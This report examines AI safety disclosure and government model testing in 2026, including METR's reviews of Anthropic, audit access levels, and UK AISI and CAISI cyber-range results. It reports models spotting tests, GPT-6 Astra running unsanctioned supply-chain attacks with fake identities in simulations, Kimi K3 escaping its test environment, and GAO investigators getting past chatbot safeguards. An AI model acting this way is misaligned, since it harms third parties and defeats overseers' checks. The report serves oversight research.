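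METR's reviewers worked from the internal version of the report, which includes examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. After seeing those examples, they thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They still agreed that the risk was low, but a regulator with only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much. This mistake would become more dangerous as models improve, because the judgment that the risk was low rested mainly on what the models could not yet do.

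Anthropic has said it omitted descriptions of certain monitoring weaknesses from the public report to keep them out of search engines and the training data of future models. That is a good reason not to publish them, but it wouldn't apply to a confidential filing with a regulator.

The review was fairly light, since METR saw only the internal report. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact what METR wrote, but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

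METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that AI development there was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

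Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would increase the danger by showing other companies how to achieve it. If he is right, publication does some harm, and Grossman and Milgrom's argument no longer applies. Outsiders can't tell whether the missing pages contain bad news, trade secrets or both.

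On the same day, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Most of this evidence concerns Anthropic, largely because Anthropic has let outsiders look, so it would be unfair to conclude that its reports are worse than those of companies that have shown less. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in 2026. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him as saying that the companies building this technology aren't "being nearly careful enough".

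### Can private reviewers do the regulator's checking?

Anthropic now wants outside evaluators to do much more of this work. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that a company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it should let trusted outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. Six METR employees now have access close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Newer evaluators get less access and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

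These terms were negotiated. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in the Indian Express, cites people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as October 5, both Anthropic and OpenAI sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not ask to approve the full text.

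Money is another difficulty. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic said when announcing the deal that pooled or government funding would be better. METR takes no money from AI developers but still depends on their cooperation. One co-author of its November assessment declined a job offer that Anthropic made during the project, and METR has since changed its rules so that someone in that position would have to step aside. Mother Jones points out that Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, who must meet much stricter standards of independence.

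Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the lowest, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Only at the highest could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. The paper's admission of these limits is more believable because some of its many authors work for organisations that do or might do such audits, and so have an interest in the field's growth.

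### How older industries make company data usable

Governments have relied on companies' own tests in other industries for decades. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* suggests borrowing from these older systems. It found that AI companies had publicly documented a specific response to only a few of the significant risks outsiders reported to them.

In the United States, a drug company designs, pays for and runs the trials of its own drug. It must send its plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before the first human trial and wait 30 days, and the agency can halt a trial that looks unsafe. Federal law also requires companies to list most later-stage trials in a public register. When a company applies for approval, it hands over data on each patient so the agency's statisticians can redo the analysis. Inspectors visit trial sites and compare the original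 records with what the company sent. The company can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, shows how much the full list of trials matters. The FDA had records of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants and considered 38 of them positive. Journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were written up as positive, and only 3 were reported as negative or doubtful. A doctor reading the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded. The FDA knew that about half had, because companies had to tell it about every trial before they knew the results.

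Car makers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal crash safety standards, and they don't need approval before selling them. The standards describe the tests in detail. In one test, the car hits a rigid barrier at up to 35 miles per hour with belted dummies inside, and a score calculated from the movement of the dummy's head must not exceed 700. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration then buys cars from dealers and has laboratories crash them. If a car fails, the agency can order a recall. This works well for cars because the test is clear and a recall removes most of the danger, but nobody can recall an AI model once its weights have leaked.

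Aircraft certification is closer to the situation in AI, because the regulator can't match the manufacturer's staff and knowledge. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX had new flight software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators for the House transportation committee reported in 2020 that four Boeing employees with delegated authority had known about the simulator result, and found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA.

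In the Boeing case, the FAA did not know which tests the company had run. Congress kept delegation but tightened it in 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems like the one Boeing tested, and the FAA approves the individual employees who act on its behalf.

A car maker tests its own vehicles' exhaust emissions and must get a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a model. The EPA repeats some of the tests in its own laboratory. Volkswagen cheated on both sets of tests with software that recognised the laboratory procedure from clues such as speed and steering, and fully turned on the emission controls only during tests. On the road, some of its diesels emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The EPA's tests missed this because they followed the same predictable procedure as Volkswagen's.

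Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen offered other explanations for more than a year. It confessed in September 2015, when regulators would not certify the next year's diesels without a proper answer. The EPA then told manufacturers that it would add tests under normal driving conditions. Volkswagen's engineers planted their software on purpose, but AI models may learn to spot a test without anyone intending it. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* says Anthropic has reported this of its own models.

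| Regime | Who defines the test | Who runs it first | How government checks | What government can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Company, with FDA review of the plan | Company | Patient-level data, site inspections | Refuse approval |
| Car crashes | Government | Manufacturer | Crashes cars bought from dealers | Order a recall |
| Aircraft | Government standards; company proposes methods | Manufacturer | Delegated employees, FAA review | Refuse certification, ground the fleet |
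| Car emissions | Government | Manufacturer | Repeats some tests, now also under road conditions | Refuse a certificate, order a recall |
| Frontier AI in California | Developer | Developer | No routine check | Seek fines in court |

### What AI disclosure is missing

In all four older regimes, the company has to meet a requirement that the government set or reviewed beforehand. Officials can examine the records or the product itself without the company's permission, and they can take the product off the market. California's law gives the state none of these powers as a matter of routine. The European Union comes closer, with its model reports and power to investigate.

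The hardest part will be defining the tests. Crash tests for cars use a standard barrier, speed and dummy. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the METR researcher Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control, and that developers don't make standardised claims that an auditor could prove or disprove. If a law required a standard test now, the test would probably be a bad one.

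A complete record of the tests is much easier to ask for, because the regulator doesn't first have to decide which tests are best. It could require developers to register each safety test before running it, keep the raw outputs and report every result. The developer in the example would then have had to hand over all ten scores. The record-keeping duty that New York dropped from its law would have been a start.

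Spot checks could also be cheaper for AI than for cars or drugs. A tester can run the same model thousands of times without wrecking anything, and officials can buy access to a public model much as the highway agency buys cars from dealers. But they would get the version with its safeguards on, which may hide what the model can do. To test a model that the developer uses only in-house, they would need the developer's consent or a law that compels access.

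## What have government testers done and found so far?

Government testers in the United States and Britain examine some models before release, with the developers' consent. Most of their published results are about hacking, and in 2026 the strongest models got better at it faster than the testers expected.

### What happens in a test before release

CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. It had announced similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, CAISI has since renegotiated the two earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. No federal law sets out how CAISI's tests should run, so the details of the testing depend on these agreements.

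When one of the five companies has a new model nearly ready, it gives CAISI's staff access for testing, often to a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that evaluators from elsewhere in the government can join in and give feedback through the TRAINS taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security. CAISI needs their help because a measurement institute employs few people who could tell whether a model's advice on a nuclear device is correct.

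Some of the knowledge needed to check such advice is secret, so the agreements also allow for tests in classified settings. Even a test question can give away a secret if it shows which step in building a weapon worries officials most. The developer will presumably learn less about these tests than about unclassified ones.

CAISI then reports back to the developer. When it signed its first agreements in 2024, it said it planned to suggest safety improvements. The developer decides what to do about them. CAISI can keep testing the model after release.

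A British case gives some idea of how much time government testers have. UK AISI tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for hacking ability from November 10 to 13, 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* (2026). OpenAI released the model in mid-November, and UK AISI published its results on December 1. Four days is long enough for automated tests but not for an uplift study, though UK AISI may have had longer for other tests.

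The two governments have also tested models together. In late 2024, they examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. Their published reports on both models covered biology and software development as well as hacking.

CAISI has since become much less open. In May 2026 it said it had done more than 40 evaluations, but it has published only a few of them, and by November it had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The White House said on August 3 that it had finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it didn't disclose the document, the measurements or the starting date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in September, according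 to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't judge how demanding most of the American tests are.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

One of the few detailed results from 2026 concerns Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on July 16. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by July 27, an irreversible step that would let anyone download and run it. The assessment came out on July 23, after the model's initial release but before the release of its weights.

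The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. One is ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. The model gets a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and has to turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for milestones such as crashing the program or reading and changing its memory. The last and most serious milestone is running code of the attacker's choice on the target.

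Kimi K3 scored 32% on this benchmark, while GLM-5.2, previously the best downloadable model at hacking, scored 24%. But Kimi K3 didn't reach the last milestone in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest US models reached it in 20 on average. Kimi K3's true success rate on such tasks could still be as high as about 7%, because 41 attempts are too few to rule that out.

The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated company network, or cyber range, that UK AISI built for attack exercises. It has about 20 machines, and a full takeover requires 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers connected Kimi K3 to the network and let it use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In ten attempts, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models. Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of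 those attempts.

Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. An attacker could also try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a run of this length at about $46 for GLM-5.2, so 22 attempts at that price would cost about $1,000. The Last Ones has no defenders, though, and in a real company the failed attempts might alert someone.

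The testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network. They had switched off the US models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but the public versions have them on. A criminal may get more help from a weaker model that cooperates than from a stronger one that refuses.

UK AISI and CAISI called the assessment preliminary. They ran only some of their hacking tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. They place models on a single scale of hacking ability, on which a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, enough to take a model from solving half of a set of tasks to solving about 91% of them. Kimi K3's position on this scale is less certain than other models' because it is based on ExploitBench alone. The testers warned that The Last Ones is easier than a real network because it has a path deliberately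 built in for the attacker and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Moonshot later published the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The assessment could warn companies in advance, but neither government could block the release by refusing a licence.

### How UK AISI's simulated networks fell

UK AISI has tested models' hacking skills since 2023 and has had to keep making the tests harder. It began by questioning chatbots, then moved on to puzzles in which the model breaks into a system to find hidden text. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

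Real attacks require many skills, but each puzzle tests only one, so UK AISI built The Last Ones, a test that combines them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, and other models soon did too.

| Model | Complete takeovers in 10 attempts | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (released February 2026) | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 | 22 |
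| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 1 | 17 |
| Strongest US models as of July 2026 | 6 and 7 | 28.5 |

These scores depend on how many tokens the model can use as well as on the model itself. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so UK AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

The first version of the model also failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. A newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

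UK AISI had warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. It spent five months working with the security company SpecterOps to build a much harder one, Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists its protections, which include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and software that monitors each machine for attacks. The designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Diario TI reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target.

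The model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login. Its task was to recover the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the main administrator account in the research part of the network. UK AISI gave it no hints about how to do this.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
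| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two Astra models generated hypotheses about the network's protected services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses and built their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges.

The conditions favored the models in several ways. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The network had no security staff to respond to an alarm. One Windows feature that protects passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most real companies' networks.

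UK AISI also misconfigured a router, which let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected servers without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, though they still had no passwords. UK AISI said the models had in effect started from "a position of assumed compromise", in a statement quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The results are therefore good evidence of what these models can do once an attacker has a foothold, but weaker evidence of whether they can gain one. UK AISI plans to fix the error and test the models separately with and without a foothold.

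Other conditions held the models back, and they might have achieved more with better tools, a larger budget or a human guide. UK AISI regards its measurements as a minimum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, took a similar view. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026), he wrote that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought the newest models could perhaps already break into some British organizations unaided, and he expected downloadable models to reach this level during 2027.

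That forecast fits UK AISI's measurements. In mid-2026 it found that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. If the same gap applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, downloadable models would match it at hacking between March and June 2027. UK AISI cautioned that the earlier gap may not predict how quickly downloadable models will match the large jumps of 2026.

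### How long a government test stays hard

Both Astra models completed Zero Energy the first time UK AISI tested them, though it had expected no public model to do so in 2026. The Last Ones remained unbeaten a little longer, but only about three months passed between the first complete takeover by any model and the first by a model that the public would soon be able to download.

An easy test can hide large differences between models. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. If UK AISI had kept using only The Last Ones, the older range, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models might all have scored near the top, and officials would have missed most of the gap between them.

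Zero Energy now has the same problem at its own level. Even a model ten times as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra could only solve every run. Time and cost remain useful measures for a while, since GPT-6.2 Astra took less than half the time and cost less than half as much as GPT-6 Astra. But they only measure how efficiently a model does this task, not which harder tasks it could do.

Building such tests takes more resources than running them. At the median price, all twelve GPT-6.2 Astra runs cost about $2,000, while the range took five months to build. If a government commissions one set of tests and expects to use it for several years, every new model will probably end up passing, or failing, in the same way. The government needs people who are always building new tests, and a law that lets them change the tests without going back to the legislature.

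### Covert tests of four chatbots

Under their agreements with developers, testers at CAISI and UK AISI usually get a special version of a model before release, along with the developer's help. By contrast, in spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, secretly tested four public chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, with their safeguards on.

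GAO randomly assigned each chatbot one of two imaginary attacks. Two got an explosives attack meant to cause mass casualties, and two got an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage. GAO tested each chatbot once, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

All four chatbots at some point refused, removed information or suspended the account. The investigators got around these protections every time and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours of testing. They combined this information with outside sources and their own experience to make plans, then consulted experts and checked what they safely could. GAO judged the plans largely viable, although IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that some answers contained mistakes,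 such as inaccurate maps.

Four successes in four tests show that a determined user could get past the safeguards, but not how often an ordinary user would succeed or which company has the best protections. MeriTalk (2026) reports that GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance and that the tests did not support comparisons among the chatbots. The chatbots did not all face the same scenario, and GAO did not reveal which one gave which answers.

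The tests did not measure uplift either. Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had given the investigators any advantage over an ordinary web search. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the scope of its work. OpenAI objected that the report didn't always separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators already knew or found elsewhere. That distinction matters a lot for estimating the danger, because a skilled investigator might write a better plan with a mediocre chatbot than a novice would with an excellent one.

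The companies also pointed out that GAO had tested older versions. OpenAI took the requests that had produced 325 of the responses and ran them on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers. OpenAI ran this check itself, using requests written for an older model. A real attacker would change tactics after a refusal, as GAO's investigators did, so the check probably makes the newer safeguards look stronger than they are.

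GAO's method would still be useful for regular testing, because the developer can't prepare a special version or choose the tester. If GAO or another agency ran more trials, used the same scenario for every chatbot and added a control group with only a search engine, it could measure how easily the safeguards fail and how much more those failures help users than a search engine does.

### Which risks have public results

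Public evidence about what AI models can do is by far the best for hacking, partly because hacking suits automated tests. Software can immediately check whether a model has recovered an administrator's password, for example, and the whole test runs on the tester's own computers. Finding out whether a model helps a novice grow a dangerous virus takes an uplift study, which compares how people perform with and without the model and is much slower.

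Public government results on biological and chemical weapons are much rarer, especially for named models. The joint reports of 2024 covered biology, but the models they examined are now far out of date. CAISI (2025) evaluated Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. The model scored close to the best US models on the science questions, but these came from general exams and give little information about its use for weapons. CAISI also measured political censorship. When asked questions in Chinese, the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party talking points in the test, compared with 7% in English. The choice of subjects seems to reflect competition with China as much as concern about catastrophic risk.

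There are also few public results on loss of control. UK AISI published one on September 28, 2026, from a pre-release propensity test of GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI asked the model to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and checked whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. Another AI system simulated the environment, so the model couldn't harm anyone, and the testers switched off the filters that would normally block such attacks.

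GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which means tampering with software that other people will install, in 29.2% of UK AISI's simulations (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026). It created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that it did this more often than two earlier OpenAI models. UK AISI chose situations in which the model might misbehave, so the percentage doesn't predict how often it would do so in everyday use. The comparison with earlier models is more informative, though it could be distorted if the models differ in how readily they notice that they are in a simulation.

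Governments have good reasons to keep some results secret. GAO withheld its prompts because publishing them could help others repeat the attacks. A transcript of a model correctly explaining how to make a nerve agent would be even more dangerous. Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, and companies may want to protect details of unannounced models.

Most of these reasons apply more to questions and transcripts than to scores. The assessment of Kimi K3 drew partly on private material, but readers could still see how the model compared with others. Even a bare score can help an attacker, though. If a government announced that one downloadable model was much better than the rest at biological weapons work, it would tell attackers which one to download. A warning about hacking has a clearer benefit, since companies can update their software and watch their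 networks more closely, while most people can't do much with a warning about a new pathogen.

The public may not know that a classified test took place. KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* reports that in June 2026 an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run a test with the company's Mythos model. The official said the model found weaknesses in highly sensitive government computer systems.

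## What does a government tester need, and does any have it?

CAISI and UK AISI can test only what developers show them, for as long as the developers allow. To do the job well, a tester needs the finished model, information about how the developer made it, several weeks for testing before release, money for computing, secure facilities and specialist staff. It also needs a legal right to demand access, and enough independence to report bad news. Neither institute has all of this.

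### What each kind of access can answer

Outside evaluators usually get black-box access: they can send the model prompts and read its replies but can't see how it produced them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that, even with black-box access, the developer can supply a version trained without refusals, let the tester turn off the filters, and show the model's written reasoning. The tester can then tell whether a model failed to answer a question because it lacked the ability or because it refused.

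Black-box testers learn about rare behavior slowly because they have to wait for it to appear. Suppose a model picks the dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question once in 1,000 tries. A tester would need about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, since 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05. With grey-box access, the tester can read the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, and so can find the 1-in-1,000 probability with a single query. This works for short answers, but an attack on a computer network has too many steps for a tester to read its chance of success from the probabilities for the first word.

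Grey-box access also lets testers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. They can train it to stop refusing requests, or add specialist knowledge, to find out what a thief could do with stolen weights.

White-box access lets testers read and change a model's internal calculations. They can look for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming or has a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behavior. Researchers have found these methods useful on downloadable models. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed model as of January 2026.

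| Access | Question it can answer | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public version only | Can a customer get past the safeguards? | What the model can do without them |
| Black-box, before release | Can the model do the dangerous task if prompted well? | Rare behavior, and abilities that prompting doesn't bring out |
| Grey-box | What could someone do by retraining the model? Where do its filters fail? | Some hidden triggers and deliberate underperformance |
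| White-box | Is the model hiding an ability or a trigger? | Unknown, because the methods are still experimental |

Information about the model makes each kind of access more useful. If a model does badly on virology, a tester who knows that the developer removed virology papers from the training data can fine-tune the model on such papers and see whether it improves. Developers sometimes share much less information. OpenAI once gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results, which is useful only if the company can be trusted.

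Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels of testing, each combining access, information and time. Level 1, for minor updates, gives testers black-box access and basic facts about the model. Level 2, for models that are much more capable than their predecessors, adds grey-box access and a detailed description of the developer's own test methods. Level 3, for cases where the decision to release a model depends on the test result, adds white-box access, full internal reports and transcripts.

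A release gate is such a case, so a government running one would need a kind of access that nobody has yet tried on a closed model. Level 2 access is more realistic. Charnock and colleagues think companies could provide it today, and CAISI and UK AISI have already had parts of it. OpenAI and Anthropic have given both institutes several versions of their filters and explained how the filters work and where they were known to fail.

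Companies have some reason to hesitate to give testers access. An outsider who can read the model's output probabilities may be able to work out details of its size and design, and a tester's notes on how to beat the filters would help an attacker. The developer can limit these risks by keeping the weights on its own servers and giving testers temporary accounts, or by letting them read sensitive documents only on its premises.

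Even with full access to a model, a tester may not know, for example, whether customers will get the same version or whether the company's staff have been using a more powerful one for months. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company. They describe four levels of assurance and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, the auditor sees more internal records and assesses risks across the company. A government test of a model that the developer has supplied is probably closer to the lowest level, which relies heavily on the company's word.

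### Time, computing and people

The European code of practice treats 20 business days as enough time for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators often get far less. They had one week with Claude Sonnet 4. UK AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2026, UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking skills in four days.

In a week, testers can run the tests they already have and find obvious weaknesses. They usually can't build a new test for something odd that they notice on the third day, or repeat one that went wrong. A longer period delays the release, and the developer may keep changing the model during it, so the version that customers get may differ from the one that testers examined four weeks earlier.

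Getting a model's best performance also takes computing power. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt on UK AISI's hardest network cost $168. Suppose an evaluation had 50 tasks of that size, and testers ran the model ten times on each task with each of five sets of prompts and tools. Those 2,500 attempts would cost $420,000. Forty such evaluations would cost about $17 million, more than CAISI can spend in a year. Developers could provide the computing power for free, but they would then decide how much testers got.

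A government tester needs a sealed environment for running tests. According to Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*, a configuration mistake let Kimi K3 reach the internet from a test environment that UK AISI had built. Tests involving nuclear or biological secrets also need classified facilities and staff with security clearances.

The most useful staff are often people the developers would like to hire or used to employ. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing, in either direction. They also want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria. They say the company should be able to correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

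### CAISI's money and influence

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put it at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put it at about $15 million for 2026, and UK AISI's at almost six times as much.

The $10 million and $15 million figures for CAISI's annual budget are both right. Congress appropriates $10 million, and a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years, adds $5 million a year. The comparisons with Britain are also consistent, since eight times the lower figure and six times the higher one put UK AISI's budget at around $80 million to $90 million. Because the loan runs out, $10 million is the better guide to what CAISI can count on, unless Congress passes one of the bills that would raise the appropriation.

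UK AISI also has more than three times CAISI's staff, though Transformer describes CAISI's people as among the strongest technical talent in Washington. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led work on aligning models at OpenAI.

CAISI's findings seem to have little effect. No company or federal agency is legally required to listen to it. CAISI tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government restricted access to the company's models in June 2026, but Transformer reports that its evaluations had little influence on what happened. That month, a White House national security memo named security officials in its section on AI threats but left out CAISI. In July the White House started Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate reports of software flaws across government, and CAISI wasn't among the participants, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

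Developers' reports give a similar impression. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, because developers choose what to publish and some of CAISI's findings may be classified.

### Who runs CAISI

CAISI had three heads between April and July 2026. The first, Collin Burns, was a former Anthropic researcher. The White House forced him out after four days, and some officials thought it did so because of the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. One can reasonably object to putting a developer's recent employee in charge of testing its models. A cooling-off rule would address that objection, but it would have to apply to every developer's staff,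 including those of companies on good terms with the president.

His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, and the administration didn't say why. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

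Meanwhile, the White House was taking a larger part in running the center. In about April, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a report by The Information relayed in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISI formally remains part of the Commerce Department.

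### What stopped in June 2026

In June 2026 Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. CAISI kept testing models and sharing results inside the government. White House officials had also made CAISI take down its May announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, though the agreements had been widely reported.

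The halt had at least one exception. In July, UK AISI and CAISI published an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. But Shen (2026) noted in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the assessment didn't name the American models used for comparison. Readers couldn't learn from it which American company's model was the most dangerous.

NIST also kept publishing guidance on test methods, including its draft on uplift studies in November. But CAISI stopped regularly publishing results for particular models, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

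Some secrecy is reasonable, but the halt also covered results that CAISI had considered safe to publish. If CAISI now found that a developer's system card understated a model's abilities, the public might not find out unless the developer or the White House disclosed it.

### UK AISI's dependence on consent

UK AISI has the money and staff that CAISI lacks, and it has allies in government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. But it has no power to demand access either, and Britain is not home to any of the major developers. A refusal by an American company, or by the American government, can therefore stop it from testing a model before release.

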